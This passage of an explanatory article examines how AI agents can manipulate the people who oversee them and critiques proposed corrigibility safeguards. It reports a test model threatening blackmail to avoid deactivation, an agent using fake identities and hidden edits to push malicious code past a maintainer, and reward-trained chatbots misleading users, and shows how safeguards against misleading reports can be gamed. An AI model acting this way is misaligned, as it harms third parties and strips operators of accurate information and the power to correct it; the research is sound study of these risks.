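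A model can manipulate people without intending to, since it can pick up the habit in training without ever calculating that manipulation would increase its reward. The experiment is strong evidence that the reward favours manipulation when manipulation can win people's approval. It is weaker evidence of how often real people's approval can be won that way, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' tastes themselves. They also call their advice setting unrealistic.

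The conversations were also too short to show whether a model would slowly make a person dependent on it, as the AI in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* does. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and the harm did not rise significantly.

### Paid raters and reward tampering

In a related study with real people, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human ratings can lead a model to mislead its raters about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues describe this as a milder version of the same effect. The raters judged the model but did not use it for their own purposes. Such a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, while a chatbot that talks to its user can adapt to that user's weaknesses.

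There is less evidence of models learning to tamper with the reward itself. Denison and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, trained models on a carefully designed series of tasks to see whether sycophancy would grow into reward tampering. This happened very rarely. The two studies differ too much to compare their rates directly, but both fit the expectation that models can influence people more easily than they can tamper with the reward. A model can influence a reader with the text it already produces, whereas tampering requires a separate action that it has to discover.

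In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that the way users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is. An operator's wording can therefore influence how closely a model's answer matches what the operator seems to want, even if the model has no plan of its own.

### Threatening the person who plans a shutdown

In May 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave several models access to a fictional user's emails. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the emails showed that the user planned to deactivate the model and was having an affair. All the models tried to avoid deactivation, some in more worrying ways than others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote that it would send details of the affair to "all relevant parties" unless the user cancelled the deactivation.

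The fictional user has the operator's role in this test because he decides whether to switch the model off. The model threatened him in an email, and an agent that handles correspondence must be able to send email. It did not attack the shutdown mechanism, so securing that mechanism would not have prevented the threat.

Anthropic named this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment. In a summary partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it reported that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to death. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. At the time, it knew of no such cases outside tests.

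The blackmail test also covers only an action that is about to happen, according to the summary. A model might instead try to influence a person who poses no immediate threat, long before any decision to switch it off. The trimmed shift report is an example, and a test that checks only for a threatening email would miss it.

The test's lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer that Anthropic wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". When a model found a milder option, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers added a line to its instructions saying the chief executive was on a plane. In the terms of the earlier calculation, they kept removing other actions that offered the model a gain until putting pressure on the user was the best one left. The test can therefore show that models will do this under some conditions, but a count of threats would not predict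 how often they occur in an ordinary office.

In July 2025, an AISI report criticised many tests of this type for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and overstating their results. It compared them to studies from the 1970s in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme examples help to identify real dangers, even if they don't show what a model will do in normal use. Both points apply to the blackmail result, which shows that models can threaten the person who controls them, but not how often they do.

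### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026, a model pressured a real person during an AISI test of how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

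In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

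The maintainer was a gatekeeper who had given the model no instructions and could not switch it off. The operators were AISI's staff, and the report describes no attempt to deceive or pressure them. It also states that no agent tried to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems. The incident is therefore no evidence that Mythos 5 resists its operators.

It does show the same route that device-only protection leaves open. The project's approval process worked in that the agent's code needed a human's consent, but the agent then tried to get that consent by deceiving the human. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's alertness rather than a technical barrier.

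Several features of the test made the behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because AISI had not thought this necessary. Publicly available models have different settings.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside AISI's own investigation of the causes, counted unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic also restarted the model from a particular point in the record of the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Every replay began in the middle of a difficult task, so the 83% is not a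 rate for ordinary use. But the gap between models shows that the situation alone did not determine what they did.

Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The company still considered it worth studying because the failures behind it are not necessarily specific to hacking tests, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

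### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for AISI's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, which is how agents usually continue a task that is too long for their memory. They then either let the model carry on or asked it whether an attack would do harm.

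Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm a real person. When Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary to state that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, the rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked the maintainer even when the summary made clear that it should not. Every other model in these recreations except Claude Opus 5.5 showed the same inconsistency to some degree.

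Mythos 5 could often give the right answer about harm when asked, but that answer did not control what it did while working on the task. This matters for Herd's suggestion that operators ask an agent what it considers manipulation and tell it to avoid that.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 varied, simulated scenarios. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking exercise. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the most common explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

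| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
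| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often just because more attacks would work. The figures measure attempts to deliver code, which may not involve influencing a human reviewer, so they are not rates of manipulation.

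### The ability to persuade

Mythos 5 failed to win over the maintainer, but it used fake accounts, which are a clumsy way to persuade someone. On 4 December 2025, *Science* published AISI's large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. Such research is relevant to whether a model could talk an operator out of a halt, but not to whether it would gain anything by doing so.

### Role-play, imitation, task pressure and suspicion of a test

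Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. If it believed this, it saw its fake accounts as part of a game, and the incident would be evidence of poor judgement about what was real. In August, AISI found mixed evidence on whether it believed this. The later experiments weaken this explanation, because the attacks continued after the researchers had told the model that the maintainer was real. The 100 scenarios also weaken it. Everything in them was simulated, but every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the internet services were real than that they were simulated, although the same run often contained both statements.

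Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 reasoned towards the conclusion that suited it. Its invalid arguments always supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and it took that view more often as the task went on, although it had no new evidence. Less capable Anthropic models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Mythos 5's reasoning resembles the motivated reasoning that Williams and colleagues found in their chatbots. However, Järviniemi and colleagues lacked details of how the models were trained and relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

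Role-play is harder to rule out in the blackmail test. The planned deactivation and the affair both appeared in the same set of emails, and a model that has learned from many stories may have continued this one in the obvious way. A model could make a threat by imitation even if it gains nothing by staying on. The operator would be no better off, but the remedy would be different, because changing how the model values shutdown would not remove a habit learned from fiction.

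Williams and colleagues could test the imitation explanation more directly because they had the same model before and after training. The original model had also learned from human writing, but it rarely encouraged drug use or lied about a booking, so training for approval must account for most of the increase in these behaviors. Imitation may still explain the political flattery, which was already common before that training.

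Task pressure is the explanation that best fits the AISI incident. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards such methods, but notes that agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model was motivated more by completing its task than by anything else. This would still be an incentive like the warehouse agent's, since the maintainer's approval was useful to Mythos 5 only for finishing its task.

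Suspicion of a test can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. A model that suspects a test of its behaviour may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, although it recognised the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's newer models suspected such a test much more often and attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

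## What has to be added to protect the operator's judgement

A better-guarded stop button would not have prevented the blackmail threat or the false reports about bookings, because both reached people through messages the model was meant to be able to send. Researchers have proposed several additions that directly address influence on the operator. Each requires designers to define something that guarding a button does not, such as what counts as manipulation or when an operator knows enough, and the proposals usually fail at this step.

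### Penalties for manipulation

The most direct addition is a penalty for deceiving or manipulating the operator. Soares and colleagues considered this in 2015 and rejected it. Suppose an agent has one goal, knows that its programmers meant to give it another, and expects them to correct the mistake if they notice it. The agent then benefits if they keep believing it has the goal they intended. A penalty for deception leaves that incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to look for unusual ways to influence their beliefs that the penalty doesn't cover.

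In the warehouse, the agent gained 230 parcels by leaving the leaning rack out of its shift report. Suppose the designers have a language model read each report and deduct 5,000 parcels if it flags the report as misleading. This deters the agent as long as the chance of a flag is above 230 / 5,000 = 4.6%. Now suppose that one misleading draft in 100 has a lower chance than that of being flagged, and that the agent can predict how likely each draft is to be flagged. If it tries 500 misleading drafts, it has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99% chance of finding one it expects to gain from sending.

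A penalty ten times as large lowers the threshold to 0.46%, but it also increases what the agent loses when the checker wrongly flags an honest report. If the checker flags 1% of honest reports, the agent now loses an average of 500 parcels per honest report, so it does best by reporting as little as it can.

Soares and colleagues also objected that, even if the definition had no loopholes, programmers should not run a search that would harm them if it succeeded, however sure they were that it would fail. They compared adding the penalty to putting a cooling element in a toaster because the heating coil burns the bread, when a better design would not produce the excess heat.

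Holtman argued that nobody can build a reliable sensor for manipulation, but still sees some use for penalties as one of several safety layers that fail for different reasons. Holtman suggests protecting the agent's computer with a decoy button in the factory, surrounded by the same burglar sensors as the computer. The agent earns a large reward for reaching the button without setting off the sensors, and pressing it shuts the agent down. An agent that learns to fool the sensors should therefore go to the decoy first. Designers could try the same with a report checker, by rewarding the agent for a misleading report that passes and then shutting it down. But they would have to know that the report was misleading, so this would work only for dangers they had planted themselves.

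A penalty also deters an agent only if it expects to incur the penalty. Holtman imagines a robot covered in pink polka dots, which the agent has never seen near its computer. The agent's learning system wrongly predicts that the alarm will almost certainly ignore such a robot, so the agent sends it in. An agent could misjudge a report checker in the same way and mislead the operator before the penalty arrived.

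### Ignoring what it gains through a person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the reward unchanged and change which effects of an action the agent counts. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. An operator's judgement also fits, since nobody can list in advance all the verdicts the operator ought to reach.

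An agent with a path-specific objective scores a possible action in three steps:

1. It takes some default action for comparison, such as sending a standard report.
2. It predicts how the delicate part of the world would develop after the default action.
3. It works out the reward that the possible action would bring if the delicate part developed in that default way.

In symbols, with *Z* for the delicate part, *a* for the possible action and *d* for the default, the score is

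E[*U* ; *a*, with *Z* as it would be after *d*].

In a causal influence diagram, this amounts to deleting every arrow from the agent's actions to *Z*. Causal indifference deletes only the arrows from those actions to the instruction.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
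|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10 |
| Push the person | The person falls into the river, no reward | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent assumes that the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it expects no gain from pushing and takes the long path, for a reward of 1.

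The agent still responds to where the person really is. When Farquhar and colleagues made 10% of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident, and then took the short path because it was clear. They also scored the agents on a scale that deducts 11 for a push. The ordinary agent got −1 and the path-specific agent got 1, or 0.9 with the random actions. Designers could add that deduction here, but the method is for cases where they can't write one.

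With this protection, the warehouse agent could read a new order and act on it, but it could not plan to benefit from changing the operator's mind. The table compares two versions, using the same actions and gains as before.

| Action | Gain if only the order is delicate | Gain if the operator's whole judgement is delicate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the leaning rack out of the report | −10 | −10 |
| Write "all racks sound" without inspecting them | 20 | 20 |
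| Pressure the operator into giving up breaks to help pack | 30 | 0 or less |

Protecting the operator's whole judgement means the agent gains nothing by pressuring the operator, because it plans as though the operator will take the usual breaks. This is an improvement on an agent that only treats its orders as fixed, and it would also stop the agent from persuading the operator to hand over passwords or money. But the false report still gains 20 parcels, because the agent saves the robots' time whether or not anyone believes the report.

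Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that the agent's unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. One example can show instability, but they know of no general way to prove stability. An operator who believes whatever the shift report contains is plainly not stable in this sense.

In a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Marking the users' preferences as delicate slowed this drift but did not stop it, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept returning to the same topics.

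The method also needs a prediction of what the operator would have thought after the default action. Experiments alone can't supply this for effects that take more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. The agent gets no credit for changing the operator's mind, even by honest means. If a warning about the rack takes ten minutes to give and is useful only because it helps the operator decide, the agent counts the lost time but not the benefit.

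### Defining a vigilant operator

An alternative is to specify how well the operator must be able to decide, whatever the agent's reasons for acting. Carey and Everitt do this with a property that they call shutdown instructability. It has three conditions, in which *U* is the human's utility and 0 stands for a neutral outcome:

- **Obedience.** If the operator requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, even if the request would never have arisen under the agent's own plan.
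- **Vigilance.** The operator requests shutdown whenever E[*U* | what the operator knows] < E[*U* if the agent shut down | what the operator knows].
- **Caution.** E[*U* if the agent shut down] ≥ 0, so stopping the agent does no harm on average.

Together these guarantee that the human is no worse off than neutral. Where the operator's information favours shutdown, a vigilant operator requests it and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. Where the information does not favour shutdown, letting the agent continue is worth at least as much as stopping it. Averaging over all these situations gives

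E[*U*] ≥ E[*U* if the agent shut down] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If stopping it would cut off a city's electricity, a vigilant operator would have good reason to leave it running.

Vigilance is a strict condition because the expected values depend on how the agent really behaves. Suppose a rack leans on 20% of shifts. Letting work continue is worth 10 if the racks are sound and −100 if one is leaning, and a halt is worth 0. If the agent writes "all racks sound" every time, its report carries no information. Continuing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so a vigilant operator would halt every shift. An operator who believes the report expects 10 from continuing and lets the work go on, and so is not vigilant.

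With honest reports, the operator can halt only the dangerous shifts and get 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. An operator who halts every shift is also vigilant, but gets 0. Honest information therefore lets people stay vigilant without giving up the agent's work.

Carey and Everitt also proved that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a test of control called non-obstruction. The test covers cases where the human's values change and their requests change with them, such as when the human goes from wanting the chatbot to continue to wanting it to stop. An agent is non-obstructive if, for every such change that leaves the human vigilant, the agent would still leave the human at least as well off as shutting down would. A manipulated operator isn't vigilant, so an agent can't pass this test just by obeying.

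### Good work that pays for manipulation

The guarantee concerns the total effect of leaving the agent on, so it still allows the agent to manipulate people about anything except shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue because it does more good than harm. The agent could also influence people's moods and preferences, or even manipulate them into being vigilant, as long as its other work made up for the harm.

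Suppose the warehouse agent's honest reports and good work are worth 8 per shift, but it also flatters the operator into buying unneeded robots, which costs 5. Leaving it on is still worth 3 more than halting it, so the operator is right not to stop it. The agent therefore satisfies all three conditions while wasting more than half of the value it produces. A more useful agent could manipulate the operator even more and still satisfy them.

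This gap partly results from a choice that makes the definition easier to test. Soares and colleagues required that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, which is a condition on its intentions. Carey and Everitt consider only the agent's actions and their consequences, so nobody needs to inspect its inner workings or assume that it maximises anything, though someone still needs to know when shutdown would be better for the human.

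Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to the three conditions, and it provably works if some policy can satisfy them. But checking two of those conditions, vigilance and caution, requires the human's true utility function. This makes the approach circular, because designers want a shutdown button in case their own version of that function is wrong. If they had the true function, they could have the agent maximise it directly and would have much less need for the button.

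For example, suppose the designers' version counts damaged stock but omits injuries, so that a leaning rack appears to be worth −5 instead of −100. After an uninformative report, continuing then appears to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. The algorithm would class the trusting operator as vigilant and would not flag the report. The error that makes the operator's judgement necessary also prevents the algorithm from detecting that the agent has misled the operator.

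Carey and Everitt suggest methods that could bring an operator closer to vigilance without a full account of human values. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, agents could learn to explain the consequences of their plans, and researchers could use tools that examine a model's internal workings to detect lies. Limits on side effects could help with caution. But the guarantee holds only if the operator is vigilant with probability 1, and they expect some of these methods to fall short of that.

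### Ranking the truth above the task

Designers may find it easier to judge whether a sentence is true than whether an operator is well informed. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds on this, using the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Nayebi lets the AI send messages and gives it five separate scores, in this order of priority:

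1. **Deference.** The AI gets +1 for waiting for the human's verdict and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for any change in the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if every sentence it sends is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing how well the situation serves a varied set of other goals, which is meant to discourage irreversible steps.
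5. **The task.** It gets a score between −*B* and *B* for ordinary usefulness.

The AI maximises the weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that the AI can't make up for a loss on a higher score by doing better on lower ones. A lie, for example, loses 2α₃. The most it could gain is α₄ on impact and 2*B*α₅ on the task, so the weights must satisfy

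2α₃ > α₄ + 2*B*α₅.

With *B* = 1 and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, a lie loses 12 points and gains at most 7.

Nayebi proved that, in a single round, the best policy always waits for the human, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, avoids irreversible steps and then does the task as well as it can. This holds even if the human makes mistakes, so it fixes a weakness of the original off-switch game, in which a sufficiently confident robot stopped asking. But Nayebi's proof that the human benefits overall assumes vigilance and caution, in Carey and Everitt's sense, a condition that a manipulated operator would fail to meet.

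A second theorem covers many rounds and any further agents that the AI creates, which inherit the same five scores. It limits the chance of failure in proportion to the errors in the AI's learning and planning. Its conditions are demanding, because the differences between the weights must exceed everything the AI might gain in later rounds. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the condition for low impact requires a margin larger than 2γ / (1 − γ) times the sum of the maximum weighted scores. That margin is always less than α₄, which is less than a quarter of the sum, so 2γ / (1 − γ) must be below 1/4 and γ must be below 1/9. An AI that met Nayebi's condition would therefore give very little importance to anything beyond the current round, whereas the agents in Holtman's car factory used a γ of 0.9.

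### True sentences that mislead

The trimmed shift report would earn full marks for truthfulness because every sentence in it is true. Sending no report would also earn full marks. The AI has no reason to exploit this if the task score matches what the human wants, but if the score counts parcels and leaves out injuries, it can choose whichever true report is most likely to win approval.

Nayebi accepts that true statements can mislead, and relies on the low-impact score to block those that would lead to irreversible outcomes. The 2026 workshop version adds that this score might include the chance that the AI enters the shutdown state within a set number of steps. The AI would lose points if its action raised or lowered that chance compared with doing nothing.

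This measure uses the *highest* chance of shutdown over everything that the people and the rest of the environment might do. A locked door would lower that chance, but a misleading report would not, because an operator who has been talked out of a halt can still press the switch. Designers could instead measure how likely the operator actually is to press it. But then an honest warning about the leaning rack would also lose points, because it makes a press more likely than silence does. To distinguish the warning from the manipulation, designers would again need to know which decision a well-informed operator would make.

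The 2025 version called the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility. The 2026 version says the design is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Someone still has to work out how a model could learn the five scores.

### A free way to refuse updates

Hudson also changes how an agent scores its actions, but starts from any goal that the designers choose. An *update* here is a change of goal or a shutdown that arrives through a proper channel. The method, which Hudson calls the corrigibility transformation, has four steps:

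1. For each action, estimate its total future value under the original goal and pay the agent that amount at once. The agent then has no need to care about rewards at later steps.
2. Let the agent attach a choice to every action: accept updates, or refuse them at no cost.
3. Pay for every action as though the agent had chosen to refuse, whatever it really chose.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting.

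The reward for an action *a* is therefore

value of *a* with updates refused + δ if the agent accepts,

where δ is the bonus. Suppose a full shift in the warehouse is worth 1,000 parcels, cutting the terminal's cable costs 10, and δ is 1. The agent gets 1,000 for working normally and refusing updates, 1,001 for working normally and accepting them, and at most 991 if it cuts the cable. It works normally and accepts.

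Because the agent can refuse an update without penalty, it gains nothing by tampering with the cable, and the bonus gives it a reason not to refuse. Hudson proved that this works for every goal that does not value preventing updates for its own sake, and that the agent performs as well as before until an update arrives. An inaccurate estimate of an action's value doesn't give the agent a reason to refuse, because the same estimate applies whether it refuses or accepts.

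Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable two kinds of tile that sent shutdown commands, and it was supposed to disable only the unauthorised kind. The transformed agent usually did so, while agents trained by other methods almost never did. In the other world, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. A large bonus for receiving updates also worked fairly well there, but it led the agent to pass by ripe fruit to get updated. Neither world contained a person whose beliefs the agent could change.

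### Testing the free refusal on the operator

The transformation removes the 230-parcel gain from trimming the report. When the agent scores its actions as if it could refuse a halt, a halt has no effect on the total, so the trimmed report is worth 990 and the honest one 1,000. But writing "all racks sound" without inspecting them saves 20 parcels and is worth 1,020, so the agent still does that, just as it would if it treated its orders as fixed.

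Hudson notes that the method does not discourage the agent from preventing updates when it can do so without giving anything up, and advises designers to make the update channel require substantial effort or resources to disrupt. Engineers can bury a cable in concrete, but they can do little to make it harder to leave a sentence out of a report, which usually takes less work than writing it.

The refusal must also not reduce the total, which depends on how the operator reacts. Suppose the agent predicts that an operator who orders a halt and sees the robots carry on will cut the power, leaving the total at 400 parcels. A halt order then lowers the agent's estimate by as much as it did in the original calculation. The agent again expects to gain 230 from the trimmed report, although it would have accepted the real order. Taylor found the same difficulty with the stuck button. To avoid it,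 the agent must calculate its estimates as if nobody would react to a refusal.

Carey and Everitt set three conditions. Hudson claims that the transformation secures obedience, but doesn't claim that it secures the other two, keeping the operator informed and making shutdown harmless. Those have to come from the original goal. Designers could choose a goal that values honest, complete reports, and the transformation would preserve it. But that part of the goal would have to be right from the start, because an operator who never hears about a problem won't send the update that would fix it.

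### Making the relationship the goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2024 that designers make corrigibility an agent's only goal instead of adding safeguards to an agent with some other goal. The agent would want to help a particular person or group, its *principal*, notice and fix the agent's flaws. Harms thinks the shutdown problem directs attention to the wrong thing, because its utility functions describe the state of a button or the world, whereas he thinks the agent should care about how it and its principal interact.

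This would address a kind of manipulation that most of the other additions miss. An agent that wants paperclips has reason to manipulate people even if they can never switch it off, because people are useful for making paperclips, while an agent with no such goal has nothing of its own to gain from them. It would also have a reason to be candid, because an uninformed operator can't correct it. The warehouse agent would therefore spend ten minutes on the warning about the rack.

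*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. The model's overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Harms warns that if a design balances corrigibility against other goals, those goals may erode it, because an agent can serve almost any other goal better by escaping correction.

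The proposal depends on a definition of empowerment, and Harms's attempt at a mathematical one failed badly. The formula was meant to measure how much a person's own choices matter. It takes how good the outcome is, by some set of values, when the person acts on those values, and subtracts how good the outcome is, by the same values, when the person acts on a different, randomly chosen set. An agent that did whatever the person requested through their actions would seem to score well.

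Harms later found that an agent could score far better by ruining the world. The person's actions usually don't match the values they hold in the imagined case in the part that the formula adds, but they do match in the part that it subtracts. An agent that can tell whether they match can obey when they don't and cause a disaster when they do, and the subtraction turns that disaster into a high score.

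For example, suppose there are two equally likely sets of values. Serving one of them is worth 1 to a person who holds it and 0 to a person who holds the other, and a disaster is worth −100 to both. Half the time the formula draws the same set twice, and the difference is 0 whatever the agent does. When the two sets differ, the obedient agent scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the destructive agent scores 1 − (−100) = 101, so their averages are 0.5 and 50.5. Real people's actions mostly do match their values, so the destructive agent would cause the disaster in the real world.

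Harms considered dropping the subtraction, but the agent might then gather power for itself whenever the person's wishes were unclear, because power would help with most of the things the person might want. Harms decided to keep the formula only as a warning. The idea of aiming at the relationship remains, but it no longer has a mathematical definition that anyone can check for an incentive to manipulate.

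Harms has also become less hopeful about correcting an imperfectly corrigible agent. The original plan assumed that a nearly corrigible agent would help its makers improve it, so that small errors would shrink over time. Harms now stresses that a small improvement in corrigibility may require a large change to the system, which may undo earlier progress. Developers may also remove the visible signs of a problem long before they remove the problem itself. An operator who relied on the agent's candour would find this especially hard to notice, because the agent's reports may look candid before they are.

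Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, which are harder to specify and leave less room for error. Jeremy Gillen, a former colleague, disagrees. In their recorded discussion, *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he doubts that an early attempt at the plan would make a superintelligent AI behave any better. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms, reports that Harms calls the plan "extremely dangerous", would rather AI development slowed down, and knows of effectively nobody who works on corrigibility full-time.
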